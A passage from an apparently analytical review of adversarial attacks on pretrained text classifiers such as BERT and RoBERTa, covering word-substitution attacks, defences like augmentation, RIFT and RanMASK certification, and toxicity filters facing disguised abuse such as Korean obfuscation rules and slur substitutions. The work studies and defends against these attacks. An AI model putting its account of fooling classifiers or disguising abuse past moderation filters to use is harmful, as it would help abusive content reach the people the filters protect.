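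| Program | Average score in context | Substitutions scoring above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

The two programs that use BERT's predictions scored worst. Masked pretraining teaches a model which words fit a gap, and words with opposite meanings often fit the same gap. "Delicious" and "disgusting" could both complete "the soup was".

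Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many successful attacks preserve the meaning of the whole text. They counted an attack as valid only if every substitution in it was valid. If $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, and $q$ is the share of single substitutions that people accept, the estimate is

$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

With $q = 0.24$, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, one that changes two words has a 6% chance, and one that changes five has less than 0.1%. By this calculation, about 4% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid, slightly fewer of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's. The claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning comes from this calculation, and no worker judged a complete attacked text.

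The more words an attack changes, the more likely the formula is to reject it. Even if people accepted 90% of single substitutions, it would reject 65% of attacks with ten of them. The formula also assumes that the quality of each substitution is independent of the others in the text. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate of the share of valid attacks too high, because people should be less willing to accept a sentence with several changes. But if good substitutions tend to occur together in the same texts, the true share is higher than the formula gives.

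### What remains of the attack results

The two human evaluations can be reconciled, because a text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label. For example, a report of a football match with a few badly chosen synonyms is still sports news. Hauser and colleagues show convincingly that most substitutions are poor synonyms, but they did not ask anyone to classify the changed texts, so their result doesn't show that BERT's errors were reasonable.

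Another experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that many long reviews still contained enough information for the right label after words were substituted. They gave the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT to two older models, a ConvNet and an LSTM. The ConvNet labelled 84.1% of them correctly and the LSTM 85.1%, about five points below their accuracy on unaltered reviews. On SNLI, the older models correctly labelled only 55% to 58% of the texts altered to fool BERT. Changing one word in an SNLI sentence pair can change the correct answer, as when "kid" becomes "girl" and the second sentence no longer follows from the first.

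Hauser and colleagues also found a flaw in TextFooler's automatic check of meaning. The program compares each new version of a text with the previous version rather than the original, so a series of small changes can add up to a large one. They repeated the attack with the comparison corrected and with stricter limits on similarity. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled texts for which the program found an error:

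| Version of TextFooler | AG's News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Same limits, compared with the original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| Strictest limits tested | 7.5% | 11.1% |

So BERT is far more robust than the first test suggested, but even under the strictest limits the program fooled it on roughly one text in ten. Hauser and colleagues didn't have people rate the attacks that succeeded under these limits.

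They also found that most of the programs pick words that rarely occur in the fine-tuning data. On AG's News, the median word that TextFooler removed occurred 736 times in the training set, while the median replacement occurred 18 times. The replacements were also often more typical of a wrong category than of the right one. A model that only counts words would make errors on such texts, and BERT seems to rely on the same cues to some extent. It may not have learned during fine-tuning how a rare synonym relates to the labels, even if it learned the word's meaning in pretraining.

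### Adding substitutions to the training data

If unfamiliar words cause the errors, training on similar substitutions should help. Jin and colleagues expanded BERT's training data with texts that had fooled it, which raised its accuracy under attack only from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Hauser and colleagues got a larger benefit without running an attack during training. For each batch, their method finds the words that most influence the loss, replaces up to 40% of all words with words of related meaning, and adds the altered texts to the batch.

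The second step happens when the classifier is in use. The program makes eight copies of a text, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each, and adds up the classifier's outputs. An attack depends on a particular combination of words, which random replacement usually breaks.

| Training and use | AG's News, clean accuracy | AG's News, attack success | Yelp, clean accuracy | Yelp, attack success |
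|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Augmented training | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| Augmented training and eight copies | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |

Success rates also fell below 5% for PWWS and BERT-Attack, but the defence caused only part of the drop. Hauser and colleagues had first required the replacements in these attacks to be closer in meaning to the original words, which alone cut the success rate on AG's News from 65% to 16% for PWWS and from 79% to 21% for BERT-Attack.

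A bigger reservation is that the attack programs searched for errors in the classifier without the eight copies, so the second step only had to repair texts designed to fool a different system. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the combined system to remain hard to attack, but they did not test it. The figures below 5% therefore don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who can query the whole system.

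They also tried masking 5% of the tokens in each copy as the second step, instead of replacing 40% of the words. TextFooler's success rate on AG's News was then 14.1%. When they masked 30% of the tokens, clean accuracy on AG's News fell to 76%. Their training had prepared the classifier for replaced words but not for masks, which seems to matter because RoBERTa has difficulty with masked input after ordinary fine-tuning.

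Adversarial training goes further than augmentation by attacking the current model throughout training. On AG's News, it lowered TextFooler's success rate to 34.5%, better than augmentation alone, but took 160 hours instead of 5.5. On Yelp it did worse than augmentation (59.5%), though Hauser and colleagues stopped that run early. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021, *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*) made the attack fast enough to use in contrastive training as well. Before fine-tuning, they train BERT without labels to give a text and its attacked version similar vectors. They report that this made BERT more robust to four attacks, and that combining it with adversarial training worked better than adversarial training alone.

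Other defences use the rarity of the replacement words. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, trained BERT to detect attacked texts as well as classify them. If the detector flags a text, their method, ADFAR, replaces rare words and some others with more common synonyms and classifies the result. These are accuracies before and after an attack by TextFooler:

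| Model | MR | IMDB | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 / 16.9 | 92.4 / 12.4 | 84.0 / 11.3 |
| BERT trained on attacked texts | 85.6 / 34.6 | 92.2 / 34.2 | 82.3 / 33.4 |
| BERT with ADFAR | 86.6 / 66.0 | 92.8 / 89.2 | 82.6 / 67.8 |

ADFAR loses almost no accuracy on clean text because it leaves most of that text unchanged. But its detector was trained on texts made by TextFooler, the same program used in this test, so its results in the table are probably better than they would be against other attacks.

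### Robust features and forgetting

In all these defences, the robustness comes from what engineers add to BERT after pretraining. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* that pretraining itself supplies general and robust linguistic features. They say that fine-tuning destroys some of these features, and that adversarial fine-tuning destroys more of them than ordinary fine-tuning does.

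Adversarial fine-tuning looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss low even for the worst permitted version of each text:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\hat{x} \in B(x)} L_\theta(x, \hat{x}, y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a text, $y$ its label and $B(x)$ the set of permitted substitutions. The loss $L_\theta$ penalises wrong predictions on the clean text and differences between the predictions for the clean and altered texts. Dong and colleagues reason that attacked texts are unlike anything in the pretraining data, so adapting to them takes the encoder further from its pretrained state. Adversarial fine-tuning also needs more passes over the data.

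RIFT keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained encoder during fine-tuning. The frozen copy processes the clean version of each text, and the encoder in training processes the attacked version. A contrastive loss, of the same form as the one used to train LOVE on misspelled words, trains the second encoder to produce a vector that can be matched to the frozen copy's vector for the same text. The competing vectors all come from texts with the same label, because the loss would otherwise spread vectors evenly over the whole space, while classification requires them to form separate groups. Removing this restriction lowered accuracy under attack by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

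The tests used BERT and RoBERTa with two attack programs, one called Genetic and the other PWWS. These are the accuracies under each:

| Encoder and dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 38.1 / 40.7 | 74.8 / 68.3 | 77.2 / 70.1 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 42.1 / 45.6 | 70.3 / 63.3 | 73.5 / 66.3 |
| BERT, SNLI | 40.1 / 19.4 | 75.7 / 72.9 | 77.5 / 74.3 |
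| RoBERTa, SNLI | 43.4 / 20.4 | 82.6 / 79.9 | 83.5 / 81.1 |

Adversarial fine-tuning added between 18 and 60 points, and RIFT another 1 to 3. Preventing forgetting in this way thus contributes far less than training on attacks, though the forgetting may be real. Clean accuracy is also low. BERT with RIFT scored 78.3% on unaltered IMDB reviews and 80.4% on SNLI, whereas Jin and colleagues measured 90.9% and 89.4% for BERT with ordinary fine-tuning. Most of this drop comes from adversarial fine-tuning, since adding RIFT to it slightly raised clean accuracy.

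The direct evidence of forgetting is weak. Dong and colleagues measured the distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned encoders' parameters, and found that it grew as adversarial fine-tuning went on and as training emphasised robustness more. But an encoder can move far from its starting point without losing anything useful, and they call this distance an imperfect measure. When they penalised it directly, accuracy under attack was lower than with plain adversarial fine-tuning in six of eight comparisons.

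RIFT's consistent gains are better evidence that something in the pretrained vectors is worth keeping. It may not be a special kind of robust feature, since any constraint that limits overfitting to a small dataset might help. One could test the claim by attacking a classifier trained on a frozen pretrained encoder and checking whether it is more robust than a fine-tuned one. Both encoders here learned from masked text, so showing that masking is responsible would also require testing encoders with other pretraining objectives.

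### Voting on masked copies

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposes another defence, RanMASK, which makes many copies of a text, replaces a large share of the words in each with the mask symbol at random, classifies every copy, and takes a vote. The classifier first has to learn the task from masked texts, much as in the masked fine-tuning of Madsen and colleagues.

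The vote makes it possible to certify a prediction, which means proving that no change to a given number of words can alter it. The proof doesn't require a list of synonyms. An earlier defence, *SAFER* (2020), averages predictions over random synonym replacements, and its guarantee covers only the synonyms the defender expects.

In a 20-word text, for example, an attacker might change 2 words. RanMASK keeps 2 of the 20 words visible in each copy and masks the other 18.

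1. There are $\binom{20}{2} = 190$ ways to choose the two visible words.
2. In $\binom{18}{2} = 153$ of them, neither visible word is one that the attacker changed. These copies are identical before and after the attack, so the classifier gives them the same labels.
3. The attack can affect only the other 37 copies, which are 19% of the total. At worst, all of them voted for the winning class before the attack and none does afterwards.
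4. The winning class therefore loses at most 0.19 of its share of the vote. If its share was above 0.69, it still has more than half and wins.

For a text of $h$ words with $k$ visible and $d$ changed, the same reasoning gives

$$p_c(x') \ge p_c(x) - \Delta, \qquad \Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k},$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the share of all possible masked copies of the original text $x$ that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $x'$ is the attacked text. The prediction is safe if $p_c(x) - \Delta > 0.5$. The changed words can be synonyms, misspellings or nonsense, but the attacker may not add or delete words.

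Longer texts have too many possible copies to classify every one. A text of 43 words, the average length in AG's News, has 123,410 possible copies with four visible words. Zeng and colleagues therefore classify a random sample of 5,000 copies and use it to calculate a lower limit for $p_c(x)$ that holds with 95% confidence.

### How many changes RanMASK can certify

The proof allows for the worst case, in which every affected copy had voted for the winning class. Zeng and colleagues use a looser condition, $p_c(x) - \beta\Delta > 0.5$, where $\beta$ is the share of affected copies that had voted for that class. Because the words an attacker will change aren't known in advance, Zeng and colleagues estimate $\beta$ by averaging over random choices of words, and find that it is close to $p_c(x)$. In the example, this lowers the required share of the vote from 0.69 to 0.62.

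However, an attacker chooses words deliberately. If a review contains a single favourable word, nearly all the copies that show it will be classified as favourable, so $\beta$ is close to 1 for an attack on that word. Certificates based on the average are therefore good estimates, but they do not guarantee robustness against every attack.

The published results below use RoBERTa as the classifier. "Certified changes" is the largest number of changed words for which at least half of the test texts were certified.

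| Words masked | AG's News, clean accuracy | AG's News, certified changes | SST-2, clean accuracy | SST-2, certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 89.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | – |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | – | – |

These certificates are probably one word too high. For a single changed word, the share of unaffected copies equals the share of masked words. With $\beta$ set to $p_c(x)$, the condition then requires $p_c(x)$ times the masked share to exceed 0.5, which is impossible if half the words or fewer are masked. Yet Zeng and colleagues report a certificate of one word at every masking rate from 20% to 50% on SST-2. This seems to be because their published algorithm raises the number of changed words until the condition fails, then returns the number at which it failed. If so, the best results would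 be four words on AG's News and one on SST-2, instead of the reported five and two.

On AG's News, with about four words of a news item visible in each copy, the vote is right 91% of the time, compared with about 94% for RoBERTa on complete text. Most news items contain several words that reveal the topic, but the sentiment of a film review often depends on one or two, so with 90% of the words masked the classifier did no better than guessing on SST-2.

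### RanMASK under attack

Zeng and colleagues also attacked the system with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which misspells words. They combined the predictions for the masked copies either by voting or by averaging the classifier's raw scores. These are the results on AG's News:

| System | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 15.8% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| RoBERTa trained on attacked texts | 23.7% | 39.1% | 49.7% |
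| RanMASK with 90% masked, averaging | 42.7% | 30.0% | 45.4% |
| RanMASK with 90% masked, voting | 55.1% | 41.1% | 57.5% |

Voting gives better results than averaging, but partly because it obstructs the attack programs. They search by following small changes in the classifier's confidence, but a vote often stays the same until it changes abruptly. The effect is clearest when only 5% of words are masked, a rate that provides no certificate. With BERT as the classifier, accuracy under TextFooler at that rate was 68.6% with voting and 13.2% with averaging. The corresponding figures for *SAFER* were 78.6% and 26.1%.

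Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend averaging for comparisons between defences, although they expect voting to be useful in practice. An attacker who tries several changes at once may still get around the obstacle voting creates. With averaging, RanMASK's advantage is much smaller than their overall conclusion suggests. Across four datasets and three attacks, it beat training on attacked texts in only 4 of 12 comparisons, three of them on IMDB's long reviews.

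One variant uses masked pretraining more directly. Instead of masking words uniformly at random, it uses a BERT-based model's predictions to mask unlikely words more often. On SST-2 with 30% of words masked, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4% and under DeepWordBug from 27.5% to 41.7%, while clean accuracy fell by about two points. Predicting words from context can therefore help find suspicious ones, although an ordinary fine-tuned classifier does not use this ability to do so.

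The guarantee doesn't depend on pretraining, because the proof holds for any classifier. Zeng and colleagues chose BERT and RoBERTa because they expected them to handle masked text well, but did not compare them with encoders pretrained in other ways. Without the defense, the two masked encoders again differed widely in accuracy under attack. On AG's News, BERT kept 5.6%, 16.3% and 16.6% accuracy under the three attacks, while RoBERTa kept 15.8%, 26.7% and 33.0%.

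### Later uses of random masking

*MaskPure* (2024) masks random words and fills the gaps before classification, so it relies more heavily on masked prediction than RanMASK does. On AG's News, it reports a maximum of two certified changes, with 60% of words masked and 94.0% clean accuracy. RanMASK also reached two changes at 60% masking, with 95.7% accuracy, so these figures do not support the paper's claim that *MaskPure* is more efficient. The paper bases that claim on the 90% masking RanMASK needed to reach its own maximum. *MaskPure* computes its certificates in a similar way to RanMASK and also reports one certified change at masking rates too low to allow any, so its numbers may be one too high as well.

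*RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking to defend search-engine ranking models against attackers who change a few words of a document to alter its position in the results. The defence replaces the ranking model with a smoothed version based on many masked copies of the document. The rationale is that a copy will seldom show all the changed words, and the few it does show are usually too weak to mislead the model. This is an empirical expectation about attacks that need several changed words, so the defence would offer less protection where one is enough.

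## Toxicity classifiers and disguised abuse

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find insults, threats and hate speech in users' messages, so that a program can hide those messages or send them to a human moderator. Some users disguise their words to avoid detection. They usually can't see the classifier's confidence scores, which TextFooler uses, but they can see which messages disappear, and they have a good idea of what people will still understand.

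### Why disguise is harder than a typing error

Typing errors fall on all kinds of words, most of which hardly affect the label, but a writer who wants to get an insult past a filter alters the insult itself. Sun and colleagues found that errors in the most informative words hurt BERT's performance by far the most.

Context also helps less with disguised abuse than with an ordinary typo. Both a compliment and an insult can follow "you are such a", so even an encoder that fills gaps very well can't determine which one the writer chose. The encoders in the Bangla news tests likewise did worst when the event word itself was misspelled. The guarantees from random masking are of little use here because they require the label to be recognisable from a small random selection of the words.

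Users also change their disguises in response to filters. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) reports that tweets from 2021 and 2022 contained new insults, deliberate misspellings, added punctuation and hostile remarks with no offensive words. It also describes a 2016 campaign in which forum users replaced slurs with the names of technology companies. A spelling checker can't undo these substitutions, and a filter that learned the new meanings might flag people who discuss the companies.

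It is harder to measure how quickly such changes make a classifier outdated. Ali and colleagues report that the accuracy of older classifiers, which were not pretrained encoders, fell from 90% to 76% on a different collection of tweets, and attribute the drop to the evolution of language. But the tweets in the second collection date from 2016 and 2017, and the first collection was published in 2017. Differences in how researchers selected and labelled the tweets seem a more likely cause.

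### Disguised Korean abuse

*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of encoders on disguised abuse. Korean writing combines letters into syllable blocks, so a writer can slightly change how a syllable sounds or looks and keep it readable. Experts in Korean linguistics studied disguised reviews on travel sites and similar platforms and wrote 17 rules for imitating them. The rules change a text's sound, appearance, script, language, spacing or order, or add symbols.

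The resulting dataset, KOTOX, starts from 2,294 pairs, each containing a toxic sentence and a harmless counterpart. A program made three disguised versions of both sentences in every pair, using two rules for one version, three for another and four for the last. Disguising the harmless sentences is important because otherwise a classifier could do well by treating all odd spelling as abuse.

People can still read the disguised text. Three native speakers restored 500 disguised sentences and scored 82 on chrF, the measure of overlapping character sequences used in the translation tests. Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter generative model, scored 36 after fine-tuning on KOTOX.

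Lee and colleagues tested three encoders as classifiers. HateBERT is a BERT with further masked pretraining on English comments from banned Reddit communities. The second encoder is a toxicity classifier from the company Unitary, and the third is a larger one from the TextDetox project, built on XLM-R. These are the F1 scores, averaged over three runs:

| Fine-tuning data | HateBERT, original | HateBERT, disguised | Unitary, original | Unitary, disguised | TextDetox, original | TextDetox, disguised |
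|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 36.3 | 33.3 | 33.6 | 79.3 | 56.8 |
| Original | 76.7 | 65.9 | 91.9 | 70.0 | 95.1 | 53.7 |
| Disguised | 77.2 | 71.7 | 92.0 | 85.0 | 96.3 | 89.6 |
| Both | 78.4 | 71.3 | 92.7 | 86.9 | 96.2 | 88.1 |

After fine-tuning on original sentences, HateBERT scored 11 points lower on disguised text than on original text, and the Unitary classifier scored 22 points lower. Fine-tuning on disguised sentences reduced these gaps to 6 and 7 points. This is noise augmentation again, and it also slightly raised scores on original text, perhaps because the disguised set contains three versions of each sentence and so gives the encoder more examples. Fine-tuning on both sets together brought no consistent further gain.

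The most striking result, the TextDetox classifier's drop from 95.1 to 53.7, is unreliable. Lee and colleagues report a standard deviation of 47.56 for the score of 95.1. Three scores between 0 and 100 with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 9, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. The score of 53.7 has a standard deviation of 27, which suggests the runs differed widely.

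### English pretraining and the Korean scores

Lee and colleagues label HateBERT and the Unitary classifier as English models, but this is a weak explanation for their very low scores before fine-tuning.

The Unitary classifier is probably multilingual rather than English. The paper's footnote points to Unitary's *multilingual-toxic-xlm-roberta*, and its appendix also describes a multilingual model. Unitary lists XLM-R as the base of its multilingual classifier and the English RoBERTa as the base of a different one. XLM-R's pretraining text includes Korean, but the toxicity training probably did not include it, since that training covered only seven languages according to Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*.

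A simpler explanation for the Unitary classifier's score of 33.3 is that it apparently gave nearly every sentence the same label. If half of the sentences are toxic and a classifier gives them all one label, its F1 is 67 for that label and 0 for the other, which averages 33.3. The Unitary classifier's score did not fall on disguised text because it was already barely distinguishing toxic sentences from non-toxic ones.

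HateBERT's score before fine-tuning is even less informative. HateBERT is a pretrained encoder without a trained output layer, so its untuned answers presumably came from random parameters, and it would have done badly on English too.

English pretraining better explains why HateBERT stayed 14 to 19 points behind the other two encoders on original Korean after fine-tuning. BERT's English vocabulary may be part of the problem, since most of the tokens that BERT received for Korean text in Rust and colleagues' tests were unknown symbols. HateBERT must have received more useful input than that, or it could hardly have reached 77. All three encoders learned by masking, so the gap has to come from other differences, such as pretraining text, vocabulary and size.

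The TextDetox classifier did fairly well on original Korean before any fine-tuning. According to TextDetox's *Multilingual Toxicity Classifier for 15 Languages (2025)*, a related model was trained on 15 languages, not including Korean. If the same is true of the classifier in this test, it applied what it had learned about toxicity in other languages to Korean. However, its untuned score varied by about 10 points between runs, which is odd because a finished classifier should give the same answers every time.

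### Random errors in hateful tweets

Random damage hurts classifiers less than deliberate disguise does. Abusaqer and Saquer (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, trained classifiers to sort hateful tweets by target: age, ethnicity, gender, religion or something else. They compared RoBERTa with their own modified version, RoBERTa-OTA, on 3,000 tweets with six kinds of artificial noise. The table gives F1 at the highest rate of each kind of noise.

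| Noise | RoBERTa | RoBERTa-OTA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.49 | 98.53 |
| 15% of characters deleted | 76.17 | 79.64 |
| 15% of characters replaced | 79.02 | 81.77 |
| 15% of characters inserted | 81.20 | 85.82 |
| 30% of words deleted | 87.10 | 87.76 |
| 30% abbreviations | 96.84 | 98.36 |
| 30% slang | 97.52 | 98.53 |

RoBERTa held up quite well, given that replacing 15% of characters damages more than half of all five-letter words. Several words in a tweet usually point to the target, which would explain why RoBERTa lost only 10 points when 30% of the words were missing. A short message containing a disguised insult has fewer such words.

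RoBERTa-OTA led RoBERTa by 4.6 points under character insertion, but it already led by 1.0 on clean text. It lost 13% of its clean-text score, compared with 17% for RoBERTa. Abusaqer and Saquer credit a small graph of facts about the five categories, which they say gives the model semantic grounding when words are corrupted. As they describe the design, the graph can't provide this because it contains the same numbers for every tweet. The network averages the graph's output over the five categories, so every tweet receives the same 32 additional values. The gain more likely comes from the extra attention layer, the different output layers or chance.

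The slang results are not good evidence of robustness. Each model's score was exactly the same with 10%, 20% and 30% slang, so the program probably found few words to replace. Abbreviations may have the same problem, since RoBERTa's score did not change between 20% and 30%. Both models also scored about 2.5 points higher on these clean tweets than in the main experiment, which suggests the sample included tweets from their training data.

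### Word substitutions in cyberbullying

*Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations* (2022) more closely matches the situation of a writer who can't query the filter. The study fine-tuned BERT on messages from Ask.fm, MySpace, Twitter and YouTube. A separate classifier picked the words that contributed most to the bullying label, and a language model such as BERT or BART proposed replacements. The attack did not check whether a replacement fooled the classifier under test.

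The substitutions nevertheless lowered BERT's F1 from 61.4 to between 43.6 and 52.0, depending on which model proposed them. BERT's recall (the share of bullying messages it detected) fell from 54% to between 36% and 44%.

Some of this loss is probably not a failure, because a person might no longer call some of the altered messages bullying. Masked prediction often proposes words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, as Hauser and colleagues found with synonym attacks. In one example from the cyberbullying study, an insult became "baby" or "teenager", and in another, "like" became "hate". The study reports that its automatic similarity measure gave opposites nearly the same scores as good synonyms.

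### From one disguise to another

If filters and disguises keep changing, noise augmentation is useful only as far as it also helps against disguises missing from the training data. The cyberbullying study tested this by adding altered bullying messages to the training set and measuring recall on several kinds of alteration. "Random edits" come from EDA, the augmentation method also used in the tests on new sources of text.

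| Added training examples | Recall, random edits | Recall, BERT's substitutions | Recall, BART's substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 39.0% | 37.8% |
| Random edits | 76.8% | 35.7% | 36.8% |
| BERT's substitutions | 60.4% | 58.5% | 57.8% |
| BART's substitutions | 61.2% | 53.9% | 62.1% |

Training on random edits helped a lot against random edits but did not help against word substitutions generated by BERT or BART. Training on BERT's substitutions helped almost as much against BART's, and to a lesser extent against random edits. The two models' substitutions are closely related, though, because both use the same method to pick which words to replace, and both insert words to which a language model assigns high probability.

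The added examples were all bullying messages, and they increased the number of such messages in the training data almost sixfold. This may have made the classifier more likely to label any message as bullying, but it can't be the whole explanation, because training on random edits did not raise recall on the substitutions. Training on BERT's substitutions did raise it, but lowered F1 on unaltered messages by 2.5 points.

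KOTOX provides newer evidence on transfer to heavier disguise. On sentences altered by four rules, HateBERT scored 63.0 when fine-tuned on original text, 66.3 when fine-tuned on sentences altered by two rules, and 68.2 when fine-tuned on sentences altered by four. Training on the lighter disguise thus gave more than half of the gain that came from training on the heavier one. All versions use the same 17 rules, so this does not test a new kind of disguise. One could test that with the existing data by leaving one group of rules out of the training set.

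Some evidence suggests that classifiers handle a disguise better when their training data contains more examples of it. After fine-tuning on KOTOX, HateBERT misclassified 27% of the sentences with changes of sound, the most common kind of disguise in the training data, and 35% to 36% of those with rearranged text or added symbols. But each sentence combines several disguise rules, so it is hard to attribute an error to one of them.

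Lee and colleagues tested generative models on real disguises by having them restore the standard spelling of 144 disguised reviews collected from travel sites and Google Maps. Fine-tuning on KOTOX raised Qwen2.5's chrF score by 21 points on KOTOX and by 11 on the real reviews. For two models specialised in Korean, the corresponding gains were 27 and 24 points (EXAONE 3.5) and 26 and 15 points (Bllossom). Training on artificial disguises helped with real ones, but by varying amounts. The test did not include the encoders, and restoring a review is a different task from recognising abuse.

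### Keeping up with new words

Another approach is to expand the encoder's vocabulary. Desai, Kewalramani and Mandal (2025), in *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation*, added a few dozen slang terms and altered spellings to BERT's vocabulary so that its tokenizer no longer splits them. They also fine-tuned BERT on subsets of the training tweets.

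With the larger vocabulary, accuracy was between 0.06 and 0.55 points higher, a difference of 3 to 27 tweets in a test set of about 5,000. Desai and colleagues conclude that the new entries improve recognition of disguised terms, but they did not test disguised text separately. The method alone would probably help little, because pretraining never included the new entries and BERT has to learn their vectors from whatever examples the fine-tuning data contain. BERTRAM and LOVE avoid this problem by computing a vector from the word's spelling.

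To find new toxic words, Ali and colleagues searched for words with vectors similar to those of 749 known toxic words. People rejected 36% of the suggestions as harmless or irrelevant, so the search can't safely update a filter without human review.

A program can instead repair the text before classification. The one in *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (2019) replaces each word outside a list of accepted words with the similarly spelled word that best fits the context. The list includes dictionary words, slang and frequent words from the training tweets. This method doesn't change ordinary words that have taken on a hostile meaning, and it might turn an unfamiliar name or dialect word into an insult.

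### Missed abuse and false alarms

When few messages are abusive, a nearly useless classifier can still have high accuracy. In the cyberbullying test set, 561 of 8,562 messages were bullying, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be 93% accurate. BERT missed 46% of the bullying messages even before any substitutions.

Desai and colleagues report enough detail to separate the two kinds of error. Their dataset contains 24,783 tweets, 83% of them hateful or offensive. The results below are for BERT with its normal vocabulary and all the training data, and for three versions with words added to the vocabulary and less training data.

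| Version | Accuracy | Abusive tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal vocabulary, all data | 96.3% | 2.5% | 10.1% |
| Added words, 80% of data | 96.5% | 2.9% | 7.0% |
| Added words, 75% of data | 96.7% | 1.9% | 10.3% |
| Added words, 50% of data | 95.9% | 2.1% | 14.1% |

All four versions are within a point of each other in accuracy, but the last flags twice as many harmless tweets as the second. This difference has little effect on accuracy because only one tweet in six is harmless.

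On a real website, most messages are harmless. When Ali and colleagues ran their own filter and an existing service, Moderate Hatespeech, on 76,378 random tweets, each flagged less than 1%. If 1% of 10,000 messages were abusive and the error rates in the first row of the table applied, the classifier would catch 98 of the 100 abusive messages and flag about 1,000 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so 91% of the flagged messages would be harmless. The true share of harmless messages among those flagged would probably be lower, because a dataset with so much abuse is likely to contain harmless tweets that are unusually hard to tell from abuse. Still, moderators would have to check many harmless messages, or a program would delete them.

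These errors may affect some groups more than others. Ali and colleagues found that Moderate Hatespeech flagged a harmless post about a disabled Black woman's inventions and a mild remark about older Black people that used a verb form typical of African American English. They give examples but no error rate, and the examples don't show whether the dialect or the mention of Black people triggered the filter.

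The paper's own judgements show how easily a search for disguised hate can mistake harmless posts for abuse. Several posts that the paper presents as deliberate misspellings look like ordinary slang or dialect, including a joke about someone's haircut. It also counts "typical sigma behavior" as hate speech that the other filter missed. If annotators label such posts as abuse, a classifier will learn to flag them, and those false alarms will count as correct answers in its test score.

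Training on disguised abuse could make this worse. The cyberbullying study altered only bullying messages, so the classifier may have learned to associate unusual wording with bullying. The test would not reveal this error because its harmless messages were all unaltered. KOTOX reduces the risk by disguising harmless sentences as well, but its F1 scores combine missed abuse with false alarms. Reporting how often each classifier flags disguised harmless sentences would show how it handles harmless messages from people who spell unusually.
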